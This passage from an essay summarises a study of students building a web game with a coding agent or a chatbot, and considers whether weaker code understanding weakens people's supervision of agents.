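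Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, studied whether people understand the program they have just made. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered questions about their own code and had to add features to it without the agent.

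Students who used the agent built better games than those who used the chatbot, but understood them less well. When they had to extend their games, they did not do much better than the chatbot users, even though they started from more complete code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Most still preferred the agent.

How students accepted the agent's changes was related to what they understood. The seven who accepted edits file by file answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 per cent for the six who let edits through by sending the next prompt. Balepur and colleagues call this finding exploratory. The file-by-file group had also scored 11 points higher on an earlier test of background knowledge, so accepting each file separately may be more a sign of understanding than a cause of it.

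Both experiments concern skills and knowledge that people had not yet acquired. They are therefore closer to the case of the flight 447 co-pilots, who had never learned to fly by hand at high altitude, and are not evidence of the kind of deskilling debated for the Polish endoscopists. Each experiment also lasted no more than a few hours, and a programmer who delegates a first attempt may learn the library later, when something breaks.

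Neither experiment tested whether participants could spot a dangerous command, which may require different knowledge from explaining a web game. A direct test would train two groups for several months, one with agents and one mostly without, and then measure how often each group caught harmful actions planted in projects they cared about. Until someone runs such a test, it is only a plausible inference that weaker understanding leads to weaker supervision. The user who asked the agent to delete old branches knows better than any classifier whether she meant to include the shared ones, but she can stop a mistake in time only if she can tell that the command would delete them.
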